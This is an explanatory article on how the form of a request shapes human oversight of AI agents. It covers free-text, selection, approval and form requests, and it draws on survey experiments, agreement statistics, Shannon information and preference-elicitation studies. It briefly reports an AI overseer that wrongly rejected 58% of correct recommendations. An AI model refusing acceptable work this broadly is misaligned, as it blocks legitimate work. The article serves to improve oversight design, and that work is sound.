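# How the form of a question shapes human oversight of AI: free text, selection, approval and multi-field requests

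## Four ways to ask a reviewer, and how to judge the answers

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check, direct or stop what an AI system does. Much of it happens through requests, in which a program pauses, sends a person a question and acts on the reply. An AI agent, a program in which a language model picks the next step and other code carries it out, may pause before it deletes a file or sends an email. A company that trains a language model may ask paid workers which of two answers is better. A hospital system may show a doctor a drafted reply to a patient and wait for approval. The reviewer is the person who judges, chooses, approves or supplies information in these cases.

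The format of a request determines which replies the software can receive and influences how carefully the reviewer looks before replying. The design shows which replies are possible, but finding out how reviewers behave takes experiments. Much of the evidence comes from opinion surveys, prescribing systems and translation rather than from AI oversight.

Four formats cover most cases. In a free-text request, the reviewer answers in their own words. In a selection request, the reviewer picks one or more options from a list. In an approval request, the reviewer accepts or refuses a single proposed action or text; in approval with edits, the reviewer may change the proposal before accepting it. A multi-field request is a form that collects several typed answers at once, where "typed" means that the software knows in advance what kind of answer each field takes, such as a number or a yes or no.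 Working agent software already mixes these formats. For example, *12 Factor Agents* (Dex, 2025), a guide for developers, uses one kind of request for free text, yes/no and multiple choice.

### One report, four requests

Suppose an agent in a company's finance department has prepared the quarterly expenses report for an outside auditor. Its developers have set it to ask a person before sending anything outside the company. The file includes a payroll sheet, with names and bank details, that the auditor didn't ask for. A careful reviewer would want that sheet removed.

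| Format | What the reviewer sees | What the software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "The quarterly report is ready. How should it go to the auditor?" and an empty box | A string: "Fine, but take the payroll sheet out first" |
| Selection | "Which version should the auditor get?" Full report / Summary only / Nothing yet | One of three values: *summary only* |
| Approval | "Send the full report to the auditor?" Approve / Refuse | One of two values: *refused* |
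| Approval with edits | The drafted email and its attachment, both open to changes, with Approve / Refuse | A decision plus the changed proposal: *approved*, payroll sheet deleted |
| Multi-field | A form with version (list), include payroll (yes/no), days until the link expires (number), comment (text) | A record: *version: full; payroll: no; expiry: 14; comment: empty* |

Free text can express more than the other kinds of reply, but it is the hardest to act on. The reviewer can raise something nobody anticipated, but a program then has to interpret it. "Fine, but take the payroll sheet out first" is a conditional approval, and a program that only searches for "fine" will send the payroll sheet with the bank details in it. A language model will usually do better, but it can also misread the reply, and the reviewer may never find out.

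A selection needs no interpretation, because the code just checks which of the k values came back and acts on it. The weakness is that someone wrote the list of options before the reviewer saw the case. The three options in the table don't include the full report without the payroll, so a reviewer who spots the problem has to choose "Summary only" or "Nothing yet", and the software records a preference the reviewer doesn't hold. Adding an "Other" option with a text box fixes this, but then the code has to interpret free text again.

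With a plain approval request, a refusal stops the email, but the agent has to guess what to change. It might next propose sending the summary, or the same file with a more polite covering note. Approval with edits returns the corrected proposal, which the software can compare with the original to find exactly what the reviewer changed. The comparison can't show whether the reviewer read the unchanged parts, so an approval without edits could come from someone who opened none of the sheets.

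The form helps in this example because its payroll field puts the question to a reviewer who never opened the file, but only if a designer thought of payroll beforehand. Software can also check each record as it arrives and return any that has a blank field or an expiry of minus three days. But each field takes time to fill in, and fields can contradict one another, as when the version is "nothing yet" and the link expires in 14 days.

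### Errors in both directions

Validity is how well an answer reflects the judgement the request is meant to capture. Reliability is how consistently the same reviewer gives the same answer on different occasions, and how consistently different reviewers agree. Answers can easily be reliable without being valid, since two reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly. Checking validity requires an outside standard, such as a set of proposals in which researchers have planted faults, so that they know which ones should be refused.

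For approval requests, that standard yields two error rates: the miss rate, which is the share of harmful or wrong proposals that reviewers let through, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of acceptable proposals that they refuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out meaningful cues from irrelevant ones. Under this view, success depends on whether the cues are accessible, observable and timely, and on whether the person can notice them and tell them apart. In the auditor example, the payroll sheet is a cue, and even a diligent reviewer cannot see it in an approval prompt that shows only the file's name.

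A miss rate means very little on its own, because a reviewer can bring it to zero by refusing everything. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, reports a miss rate of 1% alongside the wrongful rejection of 58% of correct recommendations.

Signal detection theory separates how well an overseer tells good from bad from how readily that overseer refuses. The usual measure of discrimination is

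d′ = z(share of bad proposals refused) − z(share of good proposals refused)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For 99% and 58% the result is about 2.3 − 0.2 = 2.1. An overseer who missed 14% of the bad proposals and refused 14% of the good ones would also score about 2.1. On the theory's standard assumptions these two overseers are equally discerning, and the strict one has simply set a lower bar for saying no.

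The two overseers behave very differently in practice. Out of 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, the strict overseer lets through fewer than one harmful request on average and blocks about 570 good ones. The other lets through about three harmful requests and blocks about 140 good ones. Which overseer is better depends on how harmful a leaked payroll is compared with a late report, which d′ doesn't measure. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because someone who approved all 1,000 requests without reading them would be right 98% of the time.

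Papers define "hit" and "false alarm" differently, so their rates can't be compared by name alone. *Beyond Accuracy* counts the rejection of an error as a hit and the rejection of good advice as a false alarm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which looks at people who receive advice from an AI, counts the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm. It also calculates both rates only from cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's, so its figures measure how often people change their minds and aren't directly comparable with rates over all proposals.

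Non-response is the share of requests, or of fields within a form, that get no answer. Its effect depends on how the software treats a missing answer, since treating it as refusal adds false refusals and treating it as consent adds misses. The example in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a page of developer documentation, waits seven days and then escalates or rejects the request.

Answering requests also takes time: 40 requests a day at 30 seconds each take 20 minutes of a reviewer's attention. But speed is an ambiguous sign of quality, because a reviewer who approves a request in two seconds may have found it clear or may not have read it.

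### Agreement between reviewers

To measure reliability between two reviewers, the obvious method is to give both the same requests and count how often they agree. But two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

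A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce.

If two reviewers each approve 95% of requests and decide independently, they would be expected to both approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of requests and both refuse 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, for a chance agreement of 0.905. If they actually agree on 92% of requests, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16.

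The counts behind that figure help explain it. Out of 100 requests, both reviewers approved 91 and both refused one. Each also refused four that the other approved. Because each reviewer refused only five requests, they would have agreed on at least 90% even if they had never refused the same one. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, a review of how clinicians read fetal heart traces, describes another option, which is to report agreement separately for each category. Here that gives 96% for approvals and 20% for refusals, and someone running an oversight process most needs to know the figure for refusals.

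Critics of kappa mainly object to how it behaves when most answers are the same. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or whole communities. They classified nearly all of them as "individual". Observed agreement was 0.842, but kappa was 0.042, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1, so kappa was nearly useless there. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains that raters may give mostly the same answer because they correctly see that most cases are alike, but kappa does not reflect this.

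Zec and colleagues recommend a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 0.5. For the two reviewers above, AC1 is about 0.91, while kappa is 0.16 for the same 100 pairs of answers. The low figure is the more useful warning for approval requests, because their purpose is to catch the few bad proposals and these reviewers rarely object to the same one. It doesn't show which reviewer was right. Kappa is also undefined when all reviewers always give the same answer, as in a log of unbroken approvals, because chance agreement is then 1 and the denominator is zero. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports this problem for five items on which all eight raters gave the same rating every time.

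### How much an answer can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on what any format can deliver. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measured the information in a choice among k possibilities with probabilities p₁ to pₖ as

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

H is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. H reaches its maximum, log₂ k, only when all k answers are equally likely, so the answer to a plain approval request can carry at most one bit, and a choice from a list of four options can carry at most two.

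Answers carry much less information when reviewers nearly always give the same one. A reviewer who approves 95% of requests supplies about 0.29 bits per answer, and one who approves 99% supplies about 0.08. If 85% of replies to a four-option list go to one option and the other three get 5% each, each reply yields about 0.85 bits, less than the 1 bit from an evenly split yes/no question. Adding options therefore gains little unless reviewers use them. Similarly, the fields of a form together carry at most the sum of the information in each, and they reach that sum only if they are independent. For example, a payroll field adds no information if its answer always follows from the choice of version.

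Free text can carry far more information. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50% redundant, which for 26 letters and a space works out at about 2.4 bits per character. Later estimates are nearer one bit, but even at that rate a 40-character reply could carry about 40 bits. Much of this information reflects only the choice of wording, since replies such as "Fine without the payroll" and "OK once payroll is gone" express the same judgement.

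These bit counts don't measure whether an answer is good. Shannon treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and a reviewer who decides by tossing a coin supplies a full bit each time while revealing nothing about the report. A low figure isn't always a failure either. If 95% of proposals are fine, there are only 0.29 bits of uncertainty per proposal to resolve.

### Biases in the reply

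Satisficing is giving the first acceptable answer instead of a considered one. For example, a reviewer satisfices by picking "Summary only" because it sounds safe, without opening either version. Acquiescence is a tendency to say yes regardless of the question, so the same person might say yes to both "Send the full report?" and "Hold the full report back?"

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt that someone sees repeatedly. A reviewer who reads the first request of the week properly may click through the fortieth by reflex. Anchoring is the tendency to give a final answer close to a suggested answer or draft. It is a particular worry in approval with edits and in forms with prefilled values. If the expiry field is prefilled with 14 days, the reviewer may choose a number near 14 without asking how long the auditor needs.

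Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system failed to flag it. For example, a reviewer never checks the payroll because the agent gave no warning about it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as when the agent states that the auditor needs the payroll and the reviewer agrees, even though the auditor's letter on the desk says otherwise.

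Acquiescence, habituation and anchoring can all produce the same log entry, "approved". To tell them apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time. They can reverse the question's wording to test for acquiescence, compare early prompts with late ones to test for habituation, or change the draft to test for anchoring. They can also remove the recommendation to see what reviewers would have found without it.

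## Survey experiments: open questions against lists of options

Opinion researchers have run split-ballot experiments since at least the 1940s. They divide a sample at random, give each half a version of a question that differs in one respect, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the question. Survey researchers call a free-text request an "open" question and a selection request a "closed" one.

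Most of these experiments ask the public for opinions, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that split-ballot experiments therefore test whether two versions of a question give the same result, and usually can't show which version is better.

### What people want from a job

In 1979 the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published several comparisons of open and closed questions. One of them began by saying that people look for different things in a job, and then asked, "What would you most prefer in a job?" Half the respondents answered in their own words, and coders sorted their replies into categories afterwards. The other half chose from a card with five answers on it. Kalton and Schuman give these results:

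| Answer | With the card | In own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% (coded as "stimulating work") |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% (coded as "opportunity for promotion") |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | not on the card | 17.0% |
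| Pleasant or enjoyable work | not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | not on the card | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of the people without the card gave an answer that fitted none of the five on it, while 99% of the people with the card chose one of those five.

Pay and job security got about the same percentages in both formats, so the format mattered mostly for the vaguer values. The percentages for those values would be the same under either of two explanations. Someone who would have said "I want to enjoy it" may have found nothing about enjoyment on the card and chosen accomplishment as the nearest option, in which case the card distorted their answer. Or they may have cared most about accomplishment but not thought to say so, in which case the card helped them express it.

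The format also changed the apparent differences between groups. With the card, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference. In two later experiments, the share choosing job security fell as education rose, but only in the closed version.

Schuman and Presser offered indirect evidence that a properly constructed closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one, and sometimes gives a better picture of how their answers relate to other facts about them. They did not conclude that the open answers were the true ones and that the card had distorted them.

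### The issue that decided a vote

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran a similar test after the 2008 presidential election. Its interviewers telephoned 1,500 voters and asked, "What one issue mattered most to you in deciding how you voted for president?" One group heard five issues in random order and could volunteer another, while a separate group answered in their own words. The results appear in Pew's *High Marks for the Campaign, a High Bar for Obama* (2008) and in its guide for survey designers, *Writing Survey Questions*.

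| Issue | List of five | In own words |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| War in Iraq | 10% | 9% at most |
| Health care | 8% | less than with the list |
| Terrorism | 8% | less than with the list |
| Energy policy | 6% | under 0.5% |
| Moral values, abortion or gay marriage | not on the list | 7% |
| Taxes, socialism or distribution of income | not on the list | 7% |
| All answers not on the list | 8% | 43% |

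The economy came first in both versions, but its share was much larger when voters heard a list. With the list, 68% of Obama's voters and 46% of McCain's chose the economy, compared with 50% and 18% who named it in their own words. Hearing the list thus multiplied the economy's share among McCain's voters by about two and a half and narrowed the gap between the two camps from 32 percentage points to 22.

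Pew ran an earlier version of this experiment in 2004, with 1,203 voters. Mystery Pollster (2004), a polling blog, reports that a random half heard the seven issues from that year's national exit poll, including moral values and taxes. Moral values was a top issue, but its relative importance depended greatly on how the interviewer asked. By 2008 the exit poll listed only five issues and no longer included moral values or taxes. Someone who read only that year's closed results would have had little reason to think that either issue had decided anyone's vote.

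Energy policy shows the opposite effect, since almost nobody named it unprompted but 6% chose it from the list. *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, from the health policy organisation KFF, explains that an open question shows which issues are at the front of voters' minds, while a closed one gathers their opinions on issues already on the agenda, including some they weren't thinking about. KFF considers both kinds of information valuable. An overseer might want both too, since free text shows what a reviewer noticed and a list can prompt the reviewer to consider something they had missed.

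The usual remedy for an incomplete list is to accept other answers, and Pew's interviewers did. Only 8% of the voters who heard the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who were asked the open question. If the two groups were alike, about four in five of the voters who would have named something else chose a listed issue instead. Some of them may have thought the economy mattered just as much. A visible "Other" entry with a text box might also work better than a telephone interview in which voters could give another answer but weren't told so. Still, a designer who adds "Other" to a list shouldn't assume that everyone with another answer will use it.

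### Labels, order and sequence

The wording of an option can matter as much as its presence. In January 2002, Pew asked people which of two areas should be President Bush's priority. Domestic policy got 52% and foreign policy 34%. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", that option got 52% and domestic policy 33%. The narrower option drew more people than the broad one that presumably included it. An agent's developer could see a similar shift after replacing "Remove sensitive data" with "Remove bank details".

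The position of an option usually matters less. People tend to favour the top of a list they read and, according to Pew Research Center, the end of a list they hear over the telephone. But the evidence on spoken lists is mixed. Kalton and colleagues tested four simple questions in 1978 and found, if anything, a preference of about 2% for the first option. For written lists where people could tick several answers, Pew Research Center (2019) found an average order effect of 3 percentage points across 21 surveys, although the effect for one trait was 15 points.

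Survey designers usually handle respondents' preference for the top of a list by shuffling the options for each respondent. Each respondent still has the preference, but shuffling spreads its effect evenly across the options, so it does little harm to the final percentages. When an agent asks one reviewer about one email, there are no other answers to balance the advantage of whichever option the shuffle put at the top, and the software acts on that one answer.

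Sequences of yes/no questions can produce much larger errors, even on matters of fact. Kalton and Schuman describe a 1976 telephone experiment on family income by Locander and Burton. In one version, interviewers asked whether the income was more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on up until the respondent said no. In another version, they started at $25,000 and worked down until the respondent said yes. The share reporting $15,000 or more was 37.5% in the rising version and 63.7% in the falling one. Respondents may have anchored on the first figure, and they may also have wanted to finish early, since an answer nearer the starting point ended the questions sooner. An agent that asks "Is a limit of $100 enough? $200? $500?" could skew the answer in the same way.

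### Ticking what applies, or answering yes or no to each item

When more than one answer may apply, a request can have the reviewer either tick all that apply or answer yes or no to each item. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, tested both formats on undergraduates at Washington State University. They ran 16 comparisons in two web surveys and one paper survey, with about 4,300 completed questionnaires in total. The questions covered opinions, such as the students' views of the campus, and facts, such as which food vendors they used.

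Students marked an average of 4.1 options when ticking boxes and 5.0 when answering yes or no to each option. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The largest gap came from a list of 12 descriptions of the campus, where students ticked 4.4 on average but said yes to 6.6. They spent about 36 seconds on the yes/no version of that question and about 12 on the tick-box version. Across the web surveys, the yes/no format took two and a half times as long on average.

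Smyth and colleagues suspect that the tick-box format encourages satisficing. Students who spent longer than average on the tick-box questions marked 5.6 options, against 3.7 for the others. This is fairly weak evidence, because ticking more boxes takes longer. Stronger evidence comes from ten questions whose options some students saw in the original order and others in reverse. On eight of them, the quicker students were significantly more likely to tick an option when it was among the first three than among the last three. The slower students did this on only one question.

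Another possible explanation is that the yes/no format makes people too agreeable. To test this, the researchers added "don't know" or "neutral" as a third answer to two of the questions. If undecided students had been saying "yes" out of politeness, some of them should have moved to the new answer. They didn't, and on one question the new answer mostly drew people who would otherwise have said "no".

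Yes/no questions tend to draw more yeses than tick-box lists, which doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. However, Pew Research Center reports that its 2019 study found yes/no questions tend to be more accurate, especially on sensitive subjects, and it now generally avoids tick-box lists. The gap in yeses varies more in size than in direction. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* puts it at 7.3% in Pew's study, but found gaps of only 0.05% and 3.1% in two surveys of its own. Survey mode doesn't seem to explain the variation, at least for the yes/no format, which Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) found to work similarly by telephone and on the web.

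For oversight, the most useful difference between tick boxes and yes/no questions may be what a blank means. Suppose the agent with the expenses report lists every sheet in the file and asks the reviewer to tick the ones to remove. If the payroll box stays blank, the reviewer may want the payroll sent, may be undecided or may not have read that far. Asking for a yes or no on each sheet makes a skipped item visible but takes longer. On a question about 14 possible changes to the university's budget, the yes/no format took 54.5 seconds and the tick-box format 14.4. At 40 such requests a day, the difference would come to about 27 minutes.

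### Agreeing by default

Survey researchers study acquiescence by asking people to agree or disagree with opposite statements. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, half the sample was asked whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness in the United States. The other half was asked whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame. Anyone who blames individuals should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, so the two shares should match. But 59.6% agreed with the first, and only 43.2% disagreed with the second. A pollster could have reported that most people blame individuals, or that fewer than half do, depending on which statement they used.

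The effect has been found more than once. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) describes an experiment in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, that replaced an agree/disagree question about women in politics with a choice between two positions. The change affected answers in 1974, and the result generally held up when the experiment was repeated in 1982. Pew's guide adds that less educated and less informed people are more likely to agree, and that the tendency is stronger when an interviewer is present.

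An approval request resembles an agree/disagree question, because the reviewer has to disagree with a proposal to stop it. Survey evidence gives some reason to doubt that a clear "Refuse" button would make much difference. Kalton and Schuman distinguish a token alternative, as in "Do you favour or oppose X?", from a substantive one, as in "Do you favour X or Y?" Adding a token alternative to "Do you favour X?" generally changed the answers little. Adding a substantive one often changed them a lot, though partly because it introduced new considerations. A "Refuse" button is a token alternative. If approval requests follow the same pattern, asking "Send the full report, or only the summary?" would change more decisions than making the button bigger.

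Mentioning a consequence can also have a large effect. In January 2003, 68% of people in a Pew survey favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule and 25% opposed it. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were in favour and 48% were opposed. A prompt that reads "This file contains bank details and will leave the company" may likewise get more refusals than one that gives only the file's name. Whether those refusals are better decisions depends on whether the stated consequence is real and whether the prompt leaves out others, such as a report being late if the file isn't sent.

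### Letting people say they don't know

People often answer questions they know nothing about. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that few respondents could have heard of, and 30% gave an opinion anyway. When they offered "no opinion" as an answer, the figure fell to 10% or less. Asking first, in a separate question, whether people have an opinion is a stronger filter, and typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points.

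When Schuman and Presser set the "don't know" answers aside, the balance of opinion among the remaining respondents was mostly about the same with and without the filter, although some relationships between different opinions did change. This is fairly reassuring if the concern is that offering "don't know" will attract people who do have a view. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which discusses Schuman and Presser's 1981 book, concludes from these results that researchers should offer "don't know" when they want informed opinions.

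Offering a middle position is riskier. In one series of experiments, offering a neutral answer raised the share of respondents who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points, and in another series by 15 to 49. In two of the experiments in the second series, it also changed the balance between those in favour and those against.

An approve/refuse prompt doesn't let a reviewer answer "I can't tell from this". A reviewer who sees only a file's name has to guess, and the log records the guess as a decision. If the prompt offered a "can't tell" option, the software could show the reviewer the file's contents or pass the request to someone else. But if the agent proceeds after a delay anyway, choosing "can't tell" has the same effect as approving.

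### What free text costs

More people skip open questions than closed ones, in both online and telephone surveys. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* points to effort, since picking an answer from a list is quicker and easier than writing one. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) finds that some demographic groups skip open questions more than others, and that the quality of the answers varies widely.

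Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, used questions from the Center for Political Studies and found little support for the idea that open questions partly measure how easily people express themselves. Almost everyone answered, and the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open questions in general. His data predate web surveys, so they don't show whether having to type an answer puts people off. If lack of interest is the main reason people skip open questions, a reviewer who leaves the comment box empty may still write several sentences when something seems important.

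Short answers are a separate problem, and the wording of the question can help. Charles Cannell and colleagues compared the plain question "What health problems have you had in the past year?" with a longer version that first introduced the topic and said that everyone in the survey got the same question. The longer version added no content. Answers to it weren't significantly longer, but people reported more relevant health events. The researchers suggest that hearing the topic twice gave people time to think and made the question seem more important. In another health study, the team raised the number of items in open answers by about a fifth by combining instructions to think carefully, feedback on the answers and a signed promise to be accurate.

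The position of the text box also affects what people write in it. When closed questions on a topic come first, people are much more likely to repeat ideas from them in their open answer, so Pew generally puts open questions about national problems near the start of a survey. A multi-field request with a comment box at the bottom puts the open question last. If the designer wants to learn what the reviewer noticed unprompted, the box should come before the list.

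Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, argues that closed questions came to dominate surveys because open answers were harder and more expensive to code and analyse, not because open questions had proved to be poor measures of opinion.

The result also depends on how coders group the open answers. In the work-values experiment, they put 21.3% of the answers under "stimulating work" and 17.0% under "satisfaction/liking the job". Merging the two categories would have given 38.3% and made the gap from the closed version's 59.1% look much smaller. High agreement between coders wouldn't show which grouping was better.

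A language model can do this sorting cheaply, but its codes need the same checks. Agreement with a human coder shows only that the model follows the scheme. If the scheme is poor, the model will produce poor codes at a much larger scale. An agent that acts on free text can check more directly by asking the reviewer whether it has understood them.

Follow-up questions can help with this. Cannell's interviewers chose from a set of prepared remarks, such as a reminder that some things are easy to forget and a request to think again. A language model can instead write a follow-up to fit the answer. If the reviewer says "Fine, but be careful with the payroll", the follow-up might be "What should happen to the payroll sheet?", which is still a free-text request. "So I should remove the payroll sheet?" would be an approval request, and a hurried reviewer may say yes to it whatever they originally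 meant.

### Drafting the list from open answers

The standard advice is to ask an open question first, see which answers are common and then build the list from them. Pew's guide describes this approach, and Effortmark's first recommendation is to start with open questions and test a lot.

After the first work-values experiment, Schuman and Presser suspected that the five answers on the card had been poorly chosen, so they wrote a new list using the categories from the open answers and ran the comparison twice more. The new list covered only 58% of the open answers, up from roughly 40%, and the two formats still gave different percentages for the five categories they had in common.

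This isn't quite a fair test of the advice, because the researchers also wanted to keep the theoretical purpose of the original question. A list of the five most common categories from the first experiment would have covered about 80% of those answers, but it would have left out job security and advancement, which they may have wanted to measure. In oversight, a list of the most common answers can also leave out important ones. The most common answers to "What should change in this report?" may be about layout, while the payroll problem comes up once a year and matters more than all of them.

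Schuman and Presser found no strong support for the idea that open questions are better, according to a passage from their book quoted by Rosenfeld Media. They still thought that dropping open questions altogether would be "a serious mistake", though they recognised that their finding might seem to let researchers rely on closed questions alone after enough pilot work.

Pilot work also depends on the question staying the same. A company can collect a month of free-text replies about its quarterly report and use them to write a decent list of options for the next report. It can't do that for an action that an agent has never proposed before, and some agents now write a new list of options for every question.

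### From survey respondents to expert reviewers

An expert reviewing an AI agent's action differs from a survey respondent in ways that could make these effects smaller or larger. The expert can open the file, while a voter answering a survey has to rely on memory. The expert may also have to answer for the decision. If less informed people are more likely to agree with whatever they hear, expertise should offer some protection against that tendency. But an accountant who knows expense reports well may still be an uninformed respondent, because they may know very little about what the agent put in this particular report.

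Repetition puts expert reviewers at a disadvantage. A voter hears Pew's question once, but a reviewer may see the same prompt 40 times in a day, and the survey experiments don't show how format effects change with that much repetition.

Experienced survey analysts know that small changes in a question can move the percentages, so they are cautious about raw totals and look at differences between groups instead. This often works, but not always, as the work-values results on men and women show. Oversight software lacks this safeguard, because an agent waiting for permission acts on the raw answer.

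The influence of the listed options is the effect most likely to carry over to oversight. It doesn't depend on ignorance or lack of interest, since the people in Pew's survey had just voted and presumably knew why. A reviewer who has spotted the payroll sheet and sees only "Full report", "Summary only" and "Nothing yet" is in a similar position. The reviewer's objection is more specific than a voter's priorities, which might make them more willing to use "Other", but that is a guess. Oversight researchers can test the list's influence more directly than pollsters could, because they can plant a payroll sheet in some of the files, give half the reviewers a list and the other half a text box, and count how many sheets get through in each group.

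## Preference data for language models: comparisons, ratings, yes/no questions and free text

Opinion questions have no correct answers, but researchers who study what people want from an AI system can partly check a person's replies by using them to predict how that person will judge new cases, then having the person judge those cases. If one question format leads to better predictions than another, its answers probably reflect the person's judgement better.

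### Questions from a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test with 388 participants in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. The three tasks were to predict which online articles a participant would want to read, when they would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text they would accept as email addresses. The last task is a small version of the problem of specifying what software should do.

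Each participant did one task with one method, in groups of 19 to 31, and spent up to five minutes on it. In three of the methods, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 asked the questions:

- Open questions, such as what hobbies the participant enjoys and why.
- Yes/no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- Invented examples to label, such as a made-up article about yoga and mental health that the participant might or might not want to read.

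The main baseline was a paragraph in which participants described their preferences without guiding questions. The article task had two more baselines, in which participants labelled real news articles from a collection of 160,000. Some saw a random selection, and others saw articles from 15 clusters in turn, so that the labels covered a variety of subjects.

Participants typed their replies to the yes/no questions and could add whatever they liked, so these weren't strictly selection requests. When GPT-4 asked one participant about politics and current events, they replied that they try to avoid politics but sometimes like to read political articles, an answer that yes/no buttons couldn't have fully recorded.

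GPT-4 then read the replies and estimated the probability that the participant would say "yes" to each new case. If it gave 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said "yes" and 0.2 when they said "no". The researchers measured how much this score improved on GPT-4's score with no information about the participant. They also tracked the improvement minute by minute, to give more credit to formats that helped early.

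GPT-4's questions generally improved predictions. For articles and bread, all three kinds of question did significantly better than no questions, while for email addresses only the invented examples did. GPT-4's questions also beat the participants' own paragraphs in six of ten comparisons by final score and in seven of ten by the score over time. Yes/no questions did better than the paragraph in every task, though the bread groups were too small for the difference to be significant. For articles, open questions did significantly better than labelling real articles, with both methods of choosing which articles to label. The groups were too small to establish which of the three kinds of question works best overall.

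Participants also rated how mentally demanding each method was, from 1 to 7. They generally found interacting with GPT-4 less demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to label examples or answer yes/no questions.

The paragraphs did worst on email addresses, where GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with them than with no information. This may be noise, but some participants had described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". People also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. After they saw the test cases, their average coverage rating fell from 5.3 out of 7 to 3.9 in the article task and from 5.4 to 4.8 in the bread task. An accountant who writes instructions for an agent in advance could similarly forget about payroll until they see a payroll sheet in a file.

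A model that asks people questions might also change their minds, which would make its predictions look better than they are. Li and colleagues compared the test answers of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no such effect.

### Pairwise questions for a statistical predictor

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) returned to the article task, with about 40 participants per condition. They compared open questions with pairwise ones, in which the participant chooses between two options. They also varied the predictor, which was either GPT-4 or a statistical model that could use only pairwise answers.

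The statistical model uses ten article features that GPT-4 listed, such as whether the article discusses science. It stores many guesses about how much weight this person gives each feature. Each option in a question combines two features, so there are 45 options and 990 possible pairs of options. The model picks the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, measured in bits, like Shannon's H. This tends to be a pair for which different guesses predict different choices. If every plausible guess predicts that the person would choose science and politics over sport and celebrities, the answer would not reduce the uncertainty.

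GPT-4 then words the question and adds an example article for each option. After each answer, the statistical model gives more weight to the guesses that made that answer likely. At the end, participants chose between the articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. The researchers measured how much each method had improved prediction accuracy, again giving more credit for early gains.

When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than pairwise ones. Pairwise questions with the statistical predictor, which could not use open answers, did better than either. The statistical predictor also beat GPT-4 when both used answers to the same pairwise questions, so the questions themselves can't explain the whole gain.

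The best format depends on which program will use the answer. An agent that can interpret free text can act on "Fine, but take the payroll sheet out first", but a simple rule that either sends the file or holds it needs a choice between two buttons.

The question also has to make sense to the person answering it. In one condition, participants saw each option as a raw list of features, without GPT-4's wording, and the predictions were significantly worse. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused", but thought they had worked it out and answered on that basis. The software would have recorded a valid choice even if they had misunderstood.

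Unlike Li and colleagues, Handa and colleagues found that participants rated all the methods, including open questions, as about equally demanding, though some complained that the open questions were repetitive.

An important limitation is that the test consisted of pairwise choices, the kind of judgement the statistical predictor was built to handle. Asking for a yes or no on each article might have favoured it less. Both papers also used GPT-4, and Li and colleagues used a version from June 2023. Language models have improved a great deal since, so these experiments don't show which predictor would do better today.

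### Turning comparisons into scores

Companies that train language models usually need to combine many people's judgements instead of predicting one person's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which scores responses. The developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

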